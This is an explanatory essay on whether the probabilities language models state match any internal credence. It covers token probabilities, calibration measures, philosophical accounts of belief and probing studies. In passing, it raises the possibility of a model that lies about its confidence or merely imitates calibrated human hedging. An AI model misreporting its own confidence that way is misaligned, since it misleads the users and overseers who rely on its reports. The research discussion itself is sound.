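# Whether the probabilities language models state reflect their internal credences

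## Background: a stated probability that moves while its order stays

Large language models can answer questions about uncertain matters with a number, such as a 70% chance of rain or 90% confidence that an answer is right. Researchers call this number a stated probability, a "verbalised probability" or "verbal confidence". They disagree about whether it reflects a degree of confidence that exists inside the model apart from the words. Training complicates the dispute because it can change the numbers a model writes without changing which of two claims gets the higher number.

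Suppose a model answers questions about an election with several candidates, and its developers then train it further, a step known as fine-tuning. It gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adams wins | 10% | 30% |
| Baker wins | 20% | 35% |
| Adams or Baker wins | 30% | 40% |
| Clark wins | 60% | 55% |

All four numbers have changed by the same rule: new = 0.25 + 0.5 × old. The rule moves each number halfway to 50%, so the low ones rise and Clark's falls. From highest to lowest, the order is still Clark, "Adams or Baker", Baker, Adams. A change that keeps every "higher than" relation is called order-preserving.

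The model may have become less sure about the whole election, or its confidence may be unchanged and training may have altered the number it states for each degree of confidence. In the second case, the model would be like a teacher who judges essays exactly as before but avoids extreme marks because her school told her to. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the first column from the second (old = 2 × new − 0.5), which fits a change in reporting, but a real loss of confidence could follow the same rule.

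The new numbers are also incoherent as probabilities. Only one candidate can win, yet the numbers for Adams, Baker and Clark now add up to 120%, and "Adams or Baker" is at 40% even though the two add up to 65%. That is some reason not to take the numbers at face value, though people's confidence is often incoherent too. Measurement theory addresses how much of its meaning a number keeps after such a change.

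Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but mostly gave them higher numbers: "possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The gap lies in how models and people use the words, since neither were judging the probability of a particular event.

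### How a model comes to write a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the steps. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks, which relate every token to the others. It then produces a raw score for each candidate token and converts the scores into token probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. To write text, the system picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may pick "David", then "Fincher".

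A language model samples a stated probability the same way it samples any other text. When it writes "30%" for Adams, it might have written "25%" or "35%" instead. The network gave the token "30" a probability, say 0.6. That 0.6 is the probability that "30" appears next in the text, while the 30% is the stated probability that Adams wins. A researcher can also ask "Will Adams win?" and read off the token probability of "Yes", which need not be 0.3. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probability of a continuation and the number a model states as separate measurements and does not assume they are equal.

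Another peculiarity of token probabilities is that they attach to particular wordings of a claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim has many paraphrases, each one may get a low probability even when the claim itself is not in doubt.

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which number in the hundreds of billions in large models. Pre-training sets these parameters by comparing the network's predictions with the actual next token, over a vast quantity of text, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further, using chosen examples or rewards. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one common method, in which people rate the model's outputs, developers use the ratings to train a second model to predict rewards,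 and those rewards guide further changes to the first model.

Some fine-tuning trains models directly on the probabilities they state. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, answer about 10,000 arithmetic problems and trained it to state its confidence in each answer. The target was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. If it solved a fifth of the two-digit multiplications, the target for every such problem was 20%, even when it correctly answered 10 × 10. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training by reward, in which the model makes four forecasts of a real event, the researchers score each one once they know the outcome, and the training makes the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

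Both procedures reward numbers that fit the facts, without checking whether they fit the model's own confidence, so success at either does not answer the election question. Fine-tuning also does not always improve the fit with the facts. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that training models to follow instructions improved this fit for stated confidence, while *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new tasks generally made the fit worse.

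### What a credence is

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street start from an account on which credences are mental states that, together with how much an agent values various outcomes, cause and explain what the agent does. Someone with a high credence in rain packs an umbrella, moves the picnic indoors and answers "probably" when a friend asks if it will rain. The answer is only one effect of the credence, and it can misrepresent the credence even when the other actions reflect it, because the person may be lying or using "probably" loosely.

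A credence is also different from a belief about chances. Hofweber and colleagues observe that having 99% credence that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, rather than believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France, which would be a strange thing to think.

Whether language models have credences at all is unsettled. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do but consider the evidence inconclusive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers one way to make the idea testable. It treats a model's belief as a hidden quantity behind many of its outputs, with the stated probability as one noisy measurement of it. Smolin and Wilder infer that quantity from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others. This works well for the most capable models. In weaker ones, answers to differently worded questions sometimes seem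 to draw on the same hidden quantity but express it on different numerical scales. The election example fits this pattern if the model's credal state (all its credences taken together) stayed the same while the scale changed.

### Confidence in an event and confidence in an answer

Some experiments ask a model how likely an outcome in the world is, while others ask how confident it is in its own answer, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. *OptimismBench* (2026) asks for the first kind. It casts the model as an outside observer of other people's situations and asks for the probability of an outcome, from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues asked for the second kind when they had GPT-3 state its confidence in an answer it had just given.

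A model that gives Adams a 10% chance of winning should answer "no" with 90% confidence if someone asks whether Adams will win. In general, if an event has probability *p*, confidence in the more likely yes-or-no answer is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Ranking by confidence can therefore reverse the ranking by probability. Adams comes last when the model ranks the four claims by probability, but "Adams will not win" comes first when it ranks its four answers by confidence. Those confidences are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% before fine-tuning, and 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% after.

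The election rule preserves both rankings because it treats numbers above and below 50% alike. A rule that added 20 points to each event's probability would preserve only the order of the events. Adams would go from 10% to 30% and Clark from 60% to 80%, but the answer "Adams will not win" would drop from 90% to 70%, below "Clark will win" at 80%. A report that a model's order survived fine-tuning therefore has to specify whether it means the order of the events or the order of the answers.

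In open-ended forecasting, the probability of an event and the confidence in an answer are the same number. If the question is "Who will win?" and the model answers "Clark, 60%", the 60% is both the probability that Clark wins and the model's confidence in its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasting systems that work this way. Confidence in a probability is a different quantity. For example, one can be quite sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In response to one prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the model gives the probability of the event and then its confidence in that figure.

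### Accuracy, discrimination and faithful report

Researchers often judge the accuracy of a stated probability for a single claim by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. By this measure, the same fine-tuning can make the forecasts better or worse depending on who wins the election. If Clark wins, the average score of the four probabilities rises from 0.075 before fine-tuning to 0.144 after it, so the training made the forecasts worse. If Adams wins, the average falls from 0.425 to 0.319, so the training made them better.

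Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A model is calibrated if 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other number. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

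ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total, acc(b) the share that were right and conf(b) the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of them right (75%), and it states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes a weakness of the ECE, which is that it depends somewhat on where one draws the bins.

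Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The hundred answers above score 0.58, if ties count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so, as Sarfati and colleagues point out, no rescaling that keeps the order can change it. If fine-tuning applied the election rule to a model's confidence in thousands of answers and left the answers alone, the AUROC would stay the same, while the ECE could rise or fall.

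A model's confidence can easily be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) presents data in which GPT-3.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (0.778) but was consistently too high. Stated confidence can also do badly on both measures. In the models that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) covers, it had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27 and an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, little better than chance.

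Training for calibration does not always improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that AUROC on unfamiliar material fell from 65.71 to 61.20, on a scale of 100, after one such course of training. A change that preserves the order of the stated probabilities cannot lower AUROC, so either the ranking of the answers or the answers themselves must have changed.

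These measures compare stated probabilities with facts, not with the model's own state, so a probability can match the facts without expressing the model's own confidence. Lin and colleagues raised the possibility of a model that imitates a calibrated person. For example, a model might learn to write whatever an excellent weather forecaster would write. When it gave rain a 70% chance, rain would follow 70% of the time, but the 70% would be the forecaster's estimate, and the model might have no confidence of its own.

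Lin and colleagues thought that good calibration on varied questions would make it unlikely that a model was merely imitating human expressions of doubt. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there differ so much from a person's that such imitation would not work. They also found that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers in a problem, could not account for the result. This is decent evidence against the crudest kinds of imitation, but weaker evidence that the stated probability reflects a credence, because a network could learn to predict its own success rate, as an outsider might, without using any state that guides the rest of its behaviour. Yona and colleagues still list mimicry as a basic risk for the field, since a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, and so appear modest without registering its own uncertainty.

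A report can also be faithful but wrong. If a model is 90% confident in each of a set of answers and writes "90%" beside each, it has reported its state correctly even if only 60% of the answers are right. Yona and colleagues call such a confident error an honest mistake. Fixing it requires improving the model's knowledge, because changing only how the model reports its confidence would make the report unfaithful.

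Most research has tested the numbers models state against the facts, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. Testing whether those numbers match a model's internal confidence is harder, because it requires a second quantity to stand for that confidence. Yona and colleagues use the model's tendency to give conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a score for the match between expressed and internal confidence, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0.5 when they are unrelated. If repeated answers are a poor guide to credence, a high score based on them shows little more than that two of the model's outputs agree.

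If the model's credences about the election stayed at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, then after fine-tuning it reports their order correctly but misstates every one of them. If Adams wins, the misstated numbers are still more accurate predictions than the credences. If the credences instead moved with the numbers, the new report is faithful, and the model's credences in three rival candidates now add up to 120%. The election result cannot show whether the credences moved, because the model states the same numbers in both cases.

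## What it would be for a language model to have a credence

We can tell whether a model's credences moved along with its stated probabilities only if we know what would make its credence in Adams's victory 10% rather than 30%. Philosophers and economists have developed three main accounts of credence, which differ on what could prove a stated number wrong.

### Mentalist, behaviourist and interpretationist accounts

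Keeling and Street start from mentalism, the view that credences are mental states that help to cause behaviour. On this view, the stated 30% for Adams would be wrong if the state that guides the model were a weaker confidence, such as 10%. To prove this, a mentalist would have to find that state, or infer it from its effects, and show that it drives what the model writes and does.

Keeling and Street explain that behaviourists treat credences as formal constructs derived from an agent's choices. This approach is common in microeconomics and builds on a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which applies to agents whose preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, roughly requires anyone who would prefer A to B if Adams won, and also if Adams lost, to prefer A to B before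 knowing the result. Savage proved that such an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) and that only one set of probabilities fits its choices. Behaviourists call those probabilities the agent's credences.

For example, one could offer the model a ticket that pays $100 if Adams wins. If the model would pay at most $10, its credence in Adams is 10%, assuming that it values money in proportion to the amount. If it still refuses to pay more than $10 after fine-tuning, the new figure of 30% is wrong, and a behaviourist would need no further evidence. An agent can also choose so erratically that no set of probabilities fits its choices, in which case it has no credences for a stated number to match. It might prefer a bet on Adams to one on Baker, a bet on Baker to one on Clark, and a bet on Clark to one on Adams.

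Even people may not meet that standard. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes a listener objecting to talk of models' "beliefs". The speaker replied that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether those beliefs are consistent.

Interpretationists require less. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and gives an example from a simulated town, where a character run by a language model had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like. Unless we attribute that goal to the character,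 little connects its many conversations that day.

A clock is predictable but has no beliefs, so predictability is not enough for belief. In a separate essay, Wilder argues that the predictions must come from treating the system as at least roughly rational. Otherwise, any behaviour would fit some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires. For example, a model that bets heavily against Clark might be sure that Clark will win and want to lose its money.

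An interpretationist treats the stated 30% as one more piece of behaviour to predict. The stated figure is wrong if a different credence, say 10%, makes better sense of everything else the model does. If 28% and 32% predict its behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is its credence.

The three accounts can agree about an orderly agent but differ on odd cases. One such case is an enormous table that lists a sensible response to every possible prompt. Its choices could satisfy Savage's axioms, and someone who assumed it was rational could predict them perfectly. A mentalist would still deny that it has credences, because no state of confidence inside it produces the responses.

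### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally, and in the mentalist sense. These researchers write as if they mean it that way, and they support their statements with experiments, as if there were a fact to discover.

Keeling and Street also reject two ways of reading such statements as shorthand. The first takes "the model is 75% confident" to describe token probabilities. But researchers attribute confidence in claims about films or elections, and a token probability concerns only which piece of text comes next. The second takes the statement to describe a useful number obtained from the model, whatever produces it. This would suit an engineer who only wants to warn users about likely errors, but not researchers who want models to be honest about their internal states and worry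 that a well-calibrated model might only be imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have an internal state to report.

A behaviourist reading fits researchers' practice no better. A behaviourist would look for consistent choices, but researchers mostly cite stated probabilities and repeated answers. They also expect a model's confidence to give insight into how it processes a question, which a mere summary of its choices could not do.

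The argument is convincing about researchers with these aims, and Keeling and Street allow that some others may speak loosely. But if models have no credences, every statement that literally attributes one to them is false. For any such statement to be true, a computer must be able to have the same kind of state as a brain. Keeling and Street think the simplest way to allow this is functionalism, the view that a state is a credence because of the role it plays in a system, not the material it is made of.

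### Whether credences explain what models can do

Models readily write that they are 90% sure of something. Keeling and Street don't count such reports as evidence that models have credences, because models learn to write as people do and might produce the same reports without having any. They instead consider inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that something exists because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives. People can believe in electrons on these grounds without ever having seen one.

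Keeling and Street discuss the ability to reason about space. A language model can find its way through a simulated environment with text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout from the feedback. They think it would be too quick to infer that the model has degrees of confidence about where things are. It could do the task that way, but it might instead be using statistical patterns in language that make the right words likely.

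The AI researcher Murray Shanahan makes a similar objection more strongly, writing that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote this passage in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and reply that it confuses what training rewards with how a system comes to earn the reward. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise predict better by keeping track of what is true.

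Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a small-scale example of this. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, although Othello has far too many positions to memorise. The researchers then trained probes, small separate models that read a quantity from a network's internal activations, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model had learned to represent the state of the board from the statistics of the lists.

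The objection that language models only use statistics is weak against the claim that they represent things, but better against the claim that they have credences. The Othello probes recovered which piece was on each square, but not how confident the model was about it. Other probes predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but Keeling and Street point out that they might be detecting something other than belief, such as desires that happen to be stronger for true propositions. Even if the probes do detect a belief-like state, it might not come in degrees.

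A credence would be a better explanation than separate text patterns if one quantity affected several kinds of response. A 60% confidence in Clark should affect the model's answer to a direct question, its choice between bets and its advice to someone planning for the next government, and all three should shift together when a new poll comes in. Separate patterns could produce each response, but they would give little reason to expect the responses to shift together. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden quantity predicts capable models' answers to many differently worded questions. This evidence, which Keeling and Street did not have in 2024, makes credences more plausible in those models, although Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

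Some scepticism also depends on which system is meant. A summary of Shanahan's paper from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the knowledge in a bare model to that in an encyclopedia. On his view, such a model does too little for talk of belief to make sense, but the question is open for dialogue systems, which have some contact with the world through their users. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the related view that models, like photocopiers or printing presses, only pass on what people wrote. They argue that even new text could inherit its meaning from human writing, but think the view faces a harder challenge when a model's text seems to refer to something new.

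Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. The wider dispute is also unresolved. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which suggests that more experiments alone may not settle it.

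### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting people's beliefs work badly on models. To find out whether a person thinks Clark is more likely to win than Baker, researchers can let her choose between a dollar if Clark wins and a dollar if Baker wins. They can also pay her according to the Brier score. If she states probability *x*, she gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose credence that Adams will win is 30% can then expect 79 cents if she states 30% and only 75 cents if she states 10%, so she does best on average by being honest. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

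Researchers, however, have complete access to the network. They can read and change every activation, and rerun the same prompt from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism by which the model represents a sentence as true or false, or represents a level of confidence in it, and uses that representation to produce its output. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

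**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Credences can meet this condition by having good Brier scores. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet it, with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but the sentences they used contained no negations. In work that began with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. This suggests that the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

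**Coherence.** The representation should roughly obey the rules of logic or probability, give paraphrases the same value and extend to combinations such as "Adams or Baker wins". A representation would fail if it showed strong belief in "seven is larger than two" and strong doubt about "two is smaller than seven". It would also fail if it matched the model's numbers for the election after fine-tuning. Neither models nor people can be expected to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments to their probabilities would usually make them coherent.

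**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work for different subjects. A network's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A simple probe uses a direction in that space along which true sentences lie further than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, so a probe trained on one group could misclassify the other. A representation that shifts in this way fails the condition, at least for simple probes. The model might still have beliefs, because it might represent truth differently for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because a representation without it would be of little use to researchers.

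The model should **use** the representation as one uses a belief. A probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the output, so the natural test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes to match. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The researcher alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they register as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella on the grounds that it will keep the person dry, the representation has failed the test. Use is generally hard to test, though, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and nobody knows a model's overall algorithm well enough to predict what it will do with them.

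Passing one or two of these tests is not enough. A representation of "most Westerners believe this" could be accurate about well-known facts and largely coherent without being the model's own belief. Nobody can check accuracy on an election whose result is still unknown, so a researcher would have to establish accuracy on settled facts and rely on uniformity to justify applying the probe to Adams, Baker and Clark. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the four conditions as a reason not to attribute beliefs from a single verbal report, and the same reason would apply equally to a single stated probability.

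Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile and that research on models' beliefs should be grounded in behaviour. The failures with negation support the claim about fragility. Herrmann and Levinstein's case for starting inside the network also relied on how little behaviour there was to study in 2024, and Smolin and Wilder have since worked from behaviour alone. But a mentalist wants to know what causes the behaviour, which is hard to learn from behaviour alone, so there is still a reason to look at the network.

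Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable when training changes a model's parameters. Finding that a representation meets all four conditions before and after fine-tuning therefore would not show whether the model's credence in Adams had changed. Researchers would also need a way to compare the strength of the two states.

### A credence of 0.7 and a belief that the probability is 0.7

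Suppose a probe found a representation that met the conditions, and the probe's reading for "Clark wins" was 0.7. That number might be the model's confidence that Clark will win, or it might be the chance of winning that the model firmly believes Clark has. The two can differ. For example, once a fair coin has landed, the chance that it shows heads is either 0 or 1, but if nobody has looked at it, a sensible person is still 50% confident that it shows heads.

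Some philosophers nevertheless hold that credences are thoughts about evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. The evidence about the unseen coin supports heads to degree 0.5, which matches the credence. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends this view against a well-known objection, the inscrutable-evidence argument.

The argument concerns Amy, who knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her evidence settles which digit it is, since she could in principle work it out, so she knows that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1. But she has not done the calculation, and her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5, although she does not believe that the evidential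 probability is 0.5. If this is possible, a credence cannot simply be a belief about evidential probability.

Lennertz replies that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting a claim in this sense means relying on it for some purpose, as someone might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while thinking that Einstein's theory is true. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a restaurant tip. Her parking meter is running out, so she settles on $50, though she is sure it is wrong. In the same way, Amy can use 50% to decide whether to take a bet or ask a neighbour to look for the package.

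This reply has two versions. In the first, acceptance counts as credence, so Amy has a credence of 0.5, and it is still a thought about probability. In the second, only belief counts, so she has no such credence and merely acts as if she did. Lennertz leans slightly towards the second version. It saves the theory, but a behaviourist could not accept it, because it denies that Amy is 50% confident when she bets and plans exactly as a 50% confident person would.

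In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz objects that we can make sense of someone who is confident of a claim, and bets on it, while judging that the evidence gives it a low probability. If so, "credence" cannot simply mean a belief about evidential probability. This is less damaging to Lennertz, who offers a theory of what credences are rather than a definition of the word. Another of Schwarz's objections applies to the theory as well as the definition. The numbers in a credence function are a conventional way of measuring how confident someone is, and one could use a scale from 0 to 100, or logarithms, instead, whereas the number in a belief about probability is part of what the person believes.

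A model that writes that Clark has a "70%" chance of winning may be giving a frequency, such as the share of past candidates with Clark's polling lead who won. It may instead be repeating a consensus, such as the figure most forecasters in its training data gave, or expressing its own confidence. We can check an estimate of a frequency by counting, and 60% would be a different estimate. But a model could in principle express the same confidence with a different number on a different scale.

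New information can help separate these possibilities. Suppose a model reads that forecasters give Clark a 70% chance of winning, and then reads a reliable leaked count that puts Clark far behind. A model that only repeats the consensus would still write 70% if a user asked how likely Clark was to win. If the model sharply lowered its own number but still reported the forecasters' figure correctly, it would be distinguishing its own estimate from theirs.

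Fine-tuning could also change which of these quantities the model reports. Asked "How likely is Adams to win?", it might give the frequency with which similar candidates win before training, and its own confidence afterwards. The stated probability would then change even if the frequency estimate and the credence both stayed the same. In the election example, every number moves exactly halfway to 50%, which a switch like this would be unlikely to produce, but real training need not have such regular effects.

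## How the candidate numbers are produced and whether they agree

A researcher who wants to know a model's credence in Adams's victory can get a number in four ways. She can read the token probability of "Yes", count how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly (its answer frequency), ask the model to state a probability, or train a probe on the network's activations. To treat any of these numbers as a credence, she also needs what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, a rule that connects the number to the credence.

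### Token probability

The simplest bridge principle takes a model's credence in a claim to be the probability it gives the token "Yes" when asked about that claim. Suppose that after "Will Adams win?" the model gives "Yes" 6%, "Sure" 2%, "No" 60% and "Nope" 12%, and spreads the other 20% over words that begin some other reply. The credence would then be 6%. Keeling and Street object that this ignores "Sure", which means the same thing here. Adding the affirmative tokens gives 8%, but that is still too low, because 20% of the probability went to replies that neither affirm nor deny the claim. Dividing the 8% by the 80% that went to affirmative and negative tokens combined gives 10%.

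Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by a ratio of this kind:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to *p* after the question "Is it the case that *p*?", and ds(p) is the total for all replies that dissent. Nobody can list every such reply, since they include longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", so one can approximate the totals using only "yes" and "no". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies a similar ratio to a model's verdict on its own answer, adding up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True" and of "False".

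Keeling and Street argue that the ratio fails because of hedged replies. "Probably" is a real answer to the question, unlike "triangle", so there is no reason to leave it out. But if a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, it is unclear how to combine them, since "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges because they want to ask whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence, and that question would be partly circular if such phrases helped to fix the credence. This reason is sensible, but excluding hedges means that the credence assigned to a model that nearly always answers "probably" depends only on its rare plain answers.

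A harder problem is that the ratio depends on the wording of the question. Keeling and Street note that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different token probabilities, although they ask about the same proposition. Hofweber and colleagues use one wording in their definition but don't explain why it is the right one. They also say the definition captures only "revealed belief", so it would not work for a model that lies.

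Fine-tuning can also change the ratio. If training shifted 40 percentage points of probability from "No" to "It's too early to say", the ratio for Adams would double from 10% to 20%. The model might have become less sure that Adams will lose, or it might only have learned to avoid blunt denials about elections.

### Temperature and the order of answers

A token probability also depends on a setting that the user controls. The softmax function turns the network's raw score for each token *k*, written *x*ₖ, into a probability:

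pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

*T* is the temperature. A temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring token, while a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely. Keeling and Street observe that a credence should belong to the model, so it should not change when a user raises the temperature. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, which is usually 1.

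Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose "Yes" and "No" were the only possible replies, and the probabilities of "Yes" for the four election claims were 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Raising the temperature to 2 would change these to about 25%, 33%, 40% and 55% without changing the network. The new values are close to the model's stated probabilities after fine-tuning (30%, 35%, 40% and 55%).

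Within a single question, temperature never changes the order of the answers, because the exponential function always gives a higher score a higher probability. It also preserves the order across questions that have only two possible answers, since the probability of the top answer then depends only on the gap between the two scores, divided by *T*. With three answers, the order across questions can reverse:

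| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Top answer at T = 1 | Top answer at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.50, 0.50, near 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Question B | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.52 | about 0.42 |

The model's top answer to question B has a higher probability than its top answer to question A at temperature 1, but a lower one at temperature 2. Question A has only two likely answers, which are about equally probable at temperature 1, so raising the temperature hardly changes their probabilities. In question B, raising it shifts probability from the top answer to two others. A ranking of answers by token probability can therefore depend on the temperature, even without further training.

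*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* states that rescaling by temperature preserves the ranking of confidence values, and therefore the AUROC. But its questions had four options each, so rescaling could change the ranking, although reversals may have been too rare to matter. The study's results for GPT-4o also give a reason to doubt that temperature 1 is special. Confidence was closest to accuracy at a temperature of 4.1, and the rescaled probabilities explained more of the variation in whether the model would decline to answer than the original ones did (0.153 against 0.063, where 1 would be a perfect account).

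### Answer frequency

Keeling and Street imagine asking a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. A model that names David Fincher 95 times would seem to have a credence of about 95% that he directed it. If it named Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the estimated credence in Fincher would be 40%.

When the answer is a single token sampled using the full set of token probabilities, its frequency approaches its token probability as the number of trials grows. Frequency is then a slow way to estimate the token probability, so their agreement is not evidence that either is a credence. Frequency is more useful for longer answers, because researchers can count "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" as the same answer.

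The frequency also depends on how the system picks tokens. Top-p sampling, a common method, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a model that gives "Clark" a token probability of 60% would name Clark every time. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by using temperature 1 and drawing from all tokens. They still object that nobody has explained why the variation in a model's answers should reflect its credence. It often doesn't in people. Someone who is 60% confident that Clark will win will probably say "Clark" every time if asked to name the winner a hundred times. A model trained to give its best answer might do the same.

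Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared answer frequency with stated confidence on 100 trivia questions. They drew three extra answers to each question from each of two models and counted how many matched the original. All three repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence.

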